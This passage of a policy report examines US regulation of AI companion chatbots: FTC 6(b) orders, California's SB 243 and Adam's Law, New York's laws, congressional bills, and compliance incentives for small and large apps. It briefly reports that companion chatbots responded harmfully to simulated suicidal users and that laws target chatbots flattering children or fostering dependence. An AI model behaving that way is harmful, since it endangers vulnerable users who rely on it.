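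The order also requires companies to describe any link they have found between income and how much people use the product. They must hand over their plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including investor presentations. They must also report how many employees work on trust and safety and how many work on user engagement.

The FTC asks about every protection a company considered, whether the company adopted it and, if not, why. It also asks how the company measured each protection's effect on users' experience. The order covers the results of product tests, including any that Character.AI ran on its hourly notice, and records of safety concerns that employees raised.

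In its questions on age limits, the FTC asks which methods a company considered for checking ages and why it rejected any of them. It also asks what happens when a user's messages suggest that they are a child. Replika and ChatGPT both failed outside tests of this.

The FTC issued the orders under its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. That may limit what the public learns about companion apps, since an average across the seven companies would mostly describe the large ones.

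In June 2026, nine months after issuing the orders, the FTC had not yet published its report. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, report that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it could help lawmakers who had been relying on anecdotes and would inform the agency's enforcement strategy. Any enforcement would require a separate investigation. In a statement accompanying the orders, Commissioner Meador said the FTC should act if later inquiries found violations.

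### The first California and New York laws

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026. The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and three sections of New York's business law: the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*.

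| | California (SB 243) | New York (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services, with details on the company's website | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start of a chat (once a day is enough) and every three hours, for all users |
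| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | Not part of the three-hour notice |
| Who can sue | Anyone a violation has injured | The attorney general |
| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition covers any chatbot that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A general assistant could easily fit the definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers.

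Character.AI already did much of this. It had shown a crisis pop-up and an hourly notice since October 2024. The laws required more changes from a company like Chub AI, which didn't check messages for self-harm.

The three-hour notices probably reach few people, since even the two hours a day that Character.AI claimed for its average user would not trigger one. They do reach the heaviest users, who are the right people to worry about, but most of those users already know they are talking to software.

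California's extra protections for minors applied only if the company knew that a user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to find out users' ages. The rule on sexual content covered only sexually explicit images and any statement that directly told a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so much of the written roleplay that families complained about on Character.AI seems to fall outside it.

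### Stricter laws in 2026

By June 2026, at least seven states had passed specific limits on how chatbots interact with minors. MLex (2026) lists California, Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado. In September, Pennsylvania's House passed a bill, while JCOTS studied two bills for Virginia's legislature.

California's governor signed the state's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. From 2027, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which removes most of the benefit of not knowing users' ages.

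Most of the other duties start on July 1, 2027, and apply only to companies that admit minors. By default, a child's session must end after an hour, and a child may spend no more than two hours a day on one company's chatbots. The company must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. If the company finds that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

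The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks. The same requirement covers chatbots claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A company can still show children ads related to an interest they mention in a chat, but it can't build a profile of them for advertising or sell their data.

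Together these rules bar much of what a companion app sells, so many companies will probably find it easier to exclude children. The law also encourages this. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for known minors. It deletes the earlier ones when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but their replacements don't apply until July. In between, California law would not require even the three-hour reminder.

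New York's second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bars companies from offering twelve categories of unsafe features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, unless the company offers it only for a purpose such as customer service, according to the definition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. For a company like Chai, which trains models on its users' chats, losing a model could cost far more than the fine.

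These laws do little for adults. They entitle an adult who becomes dependent on Replika to a crisis referral and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, but they don't restrict emotional dependence itself, as China's rules do for users of any age.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House passed a package of children's online safety bills, 267 to 117. The package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, which senators regard as essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them covering chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

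Individual senators have introduced narrower bills. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. In June 2026, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would ban romantic interactions with children and require parental safeguards (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In late October, Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

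### How penalties change the sums

Suppose two companion apps admit minors and have to decide whether to obey Adam's Law. One has 50,000 monthly users and the other has 12 million, the number Character.AI gave the bankruptcy court. The example needs several assumptions:

- 1.5% of each app's users live in California. About 13% of everyone who had ever used Character.AI had a US account, and roughly one American in nine is a Californian.
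- One user in ten is a minor, the share of Character.AI's US accounts registered to minors in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).
- Each user brings in $5.28 a year, Character.AI's rate in August 2026.
- An age assurance and crisis system costs $200,000 a year plus 50 cents per Californian user. Both prices are invented.
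- A company that ignores the law has a 1% chance each year of paying the full penalty for one negligent violation, $5,000 for every affected child. The 1% is also invented.

| Per year, California only | 50,000 users | 12 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 750 | 180,000 |
| Minors | 75 | 18,000 |
| Cost of the system | $200,000 | $290,000 |
| Full penalty | $375,000 | $90 million |
| Expected penalty (1% of the full penalty) | $3,750 | $900,000 |
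| Revenue from Californians | $4,000 | $950,000 |

The large company should comply, because it would spend $290,000 to avoid an expected penalty of $900,000. Complying would still save it money if the chance of a penalty were only 0.4%. The small company would spend $200,000 to avoid an expected penalty of $3,750, so complying would save it money only if the chance of a penalty were above 53%. It could instead block Californians, as Chub AI blocked Australians, and lose $4,000 in revenue. One system might satisfy several states' laws, but the small company's revenue from the whole United States would be about $34,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of compliance.

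Higher fines wouldn't solve this. For the system to be worthwhile to the small company at a 1% chance of being penalized, the full penalty would have to be $20 million, or about $267,000 per child. A company with total revenue of $264,000 a year couldn't pay that, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies here too.

Making compliance cheaper would work better. Eichen and Leong explain that California will require phone operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age bracket to apps, so apps will do much of the age check by reading that signal. If a ready-made crisis tool brought the total cost below $3,750, even the small company would have a financial reason to comply.

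The form of the penalty also matters. New York's 2025 law allows up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is more than 20 times the small company's revenue but about 9% of the large one's. At the same 1% chance, the expected penalty is about $55,000 for each. This puts far more pressure on the small company than California's per-child penalty does, but it is still less than the system costs.

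Courts may award much less than the maximum, but a company could commit several violations, and California's limit for an intentional violation is $15,000 per child. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue for damages under Adam's Law. Regulators will probably pursue well-known apps first, which would widen the gap between the two companies.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence yet on how well companies follow these laws. TechNet, a technology trade group, told California lawmakers in 2026 that there was no empirical record for judging whether SB 243 worked. TechNet also objected that the state was adding new duties while companies were still preparing to meet the old ones, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing.

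Two tests by outside researchers give some reason for doubt. When Brigham and colleagues tried 30 companion apps in December 2025, a month after New York's law took effect, only 14 showed a notice that the content came from AI. The other 16 may still have complied, since an app can show the notice only to New Yorkers. In 2026, after California's law had also taken effect, Liao and colleagues still found that Character.AI and Replika often responded harmfully to simulated users with suicidal thoughts. That team was based mostly in Singapore, where neither law applies, but a company with a good crisis system for Californians would have had little reason to withhold it from everyone else.

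California's official data won't help much at first. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, along with their protocols, and the state will publish the data. But SB 243 doesn't let the report include the number of users. A company with 20 referrals might have few users in distress or be very poor at detecting them. A simpler start would be to check each company's website for the crisis protocol that SB 243 requires it to publish.

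The best-known state cases rely on older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI for deceiving consumers, among other things, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Levy. The older laws cover conduct from before the companion chatbot laws took effect, which includes most of the best-documented harm. Attorneys general have also cited the companion chatbot laws in opposing the sale of Character.AI's platform.

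### Careful companies, small companies and excluded children

Supporters of these laws argue that holding every app to the same standard protects careful companies, because a company like Character.AI would lose fewer users to less cautious rivals such as HereHaven.

This argument is convincing for apps that regulators can find and punish, but weaker for small ones, which may do better by ignoring the law. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law also applies separately to the chatbots each company controls, so a teenager who reaches it with one company's chatbots can switch to another's.

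Critics reply that fixed costs favor large companies. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told California's legislature that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would burden its members disproportionately. The final law requires audits only every two years in most cases, and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032.

That exemption is generous enough that Character.AI, Chai and MiniMax, which all earn well under $500 million a year, are unlikely to be audited soon. The audits will mainly cover companies like OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots did much better than companion apps in most crisis tests. The audits will still be useful because these companies have many more vulnerable users, but won't show whether the companion apps have improved.

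*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that large technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. California and New York adopted definitions broad enough to cover many general assistants. TechNet objected that this would put a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork under the same time limits as a child talking to a companion chatbot. That seems a fair criticism of the two-hour limit, though a parent can change the limit.

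Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is hard to comply with and does little for children. He prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The risk of conflicting laws is real but may be smaller for age checks than he fears, since Eichen and Leong found that Colorado's draft rules would accept largely the same methods as California's.

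Ambrose also considers age verification ineffective, and other critics think it threatens privacy. In Pennsylvania, a senior Republican attacked the House bill as invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The newer laws address part of the privacy concern. New York requires at least one method that doesn't need government identification and makes companies delete age data after the check, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. An app that receives California's signal learns only the user's age bracket, but the signal may be wrong if a child enters a false age when setting up a phone.

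Excluding minors could also send them to worse apps, much as Britain's age checks seem to have sent some people to pornography sites that don't check ages. The new laws make exclusion attractive to companies, but the least careful companies have the least reason to obey. Some teenagers who lose access to an app may instead stop using companions, though there is no good estimate of how many do. Researchers could survey the same teenagers before and after July 2027 about which apps they use. If most of those who leave the large apps move to small ones without protections, the critics of exclusion will have been right.
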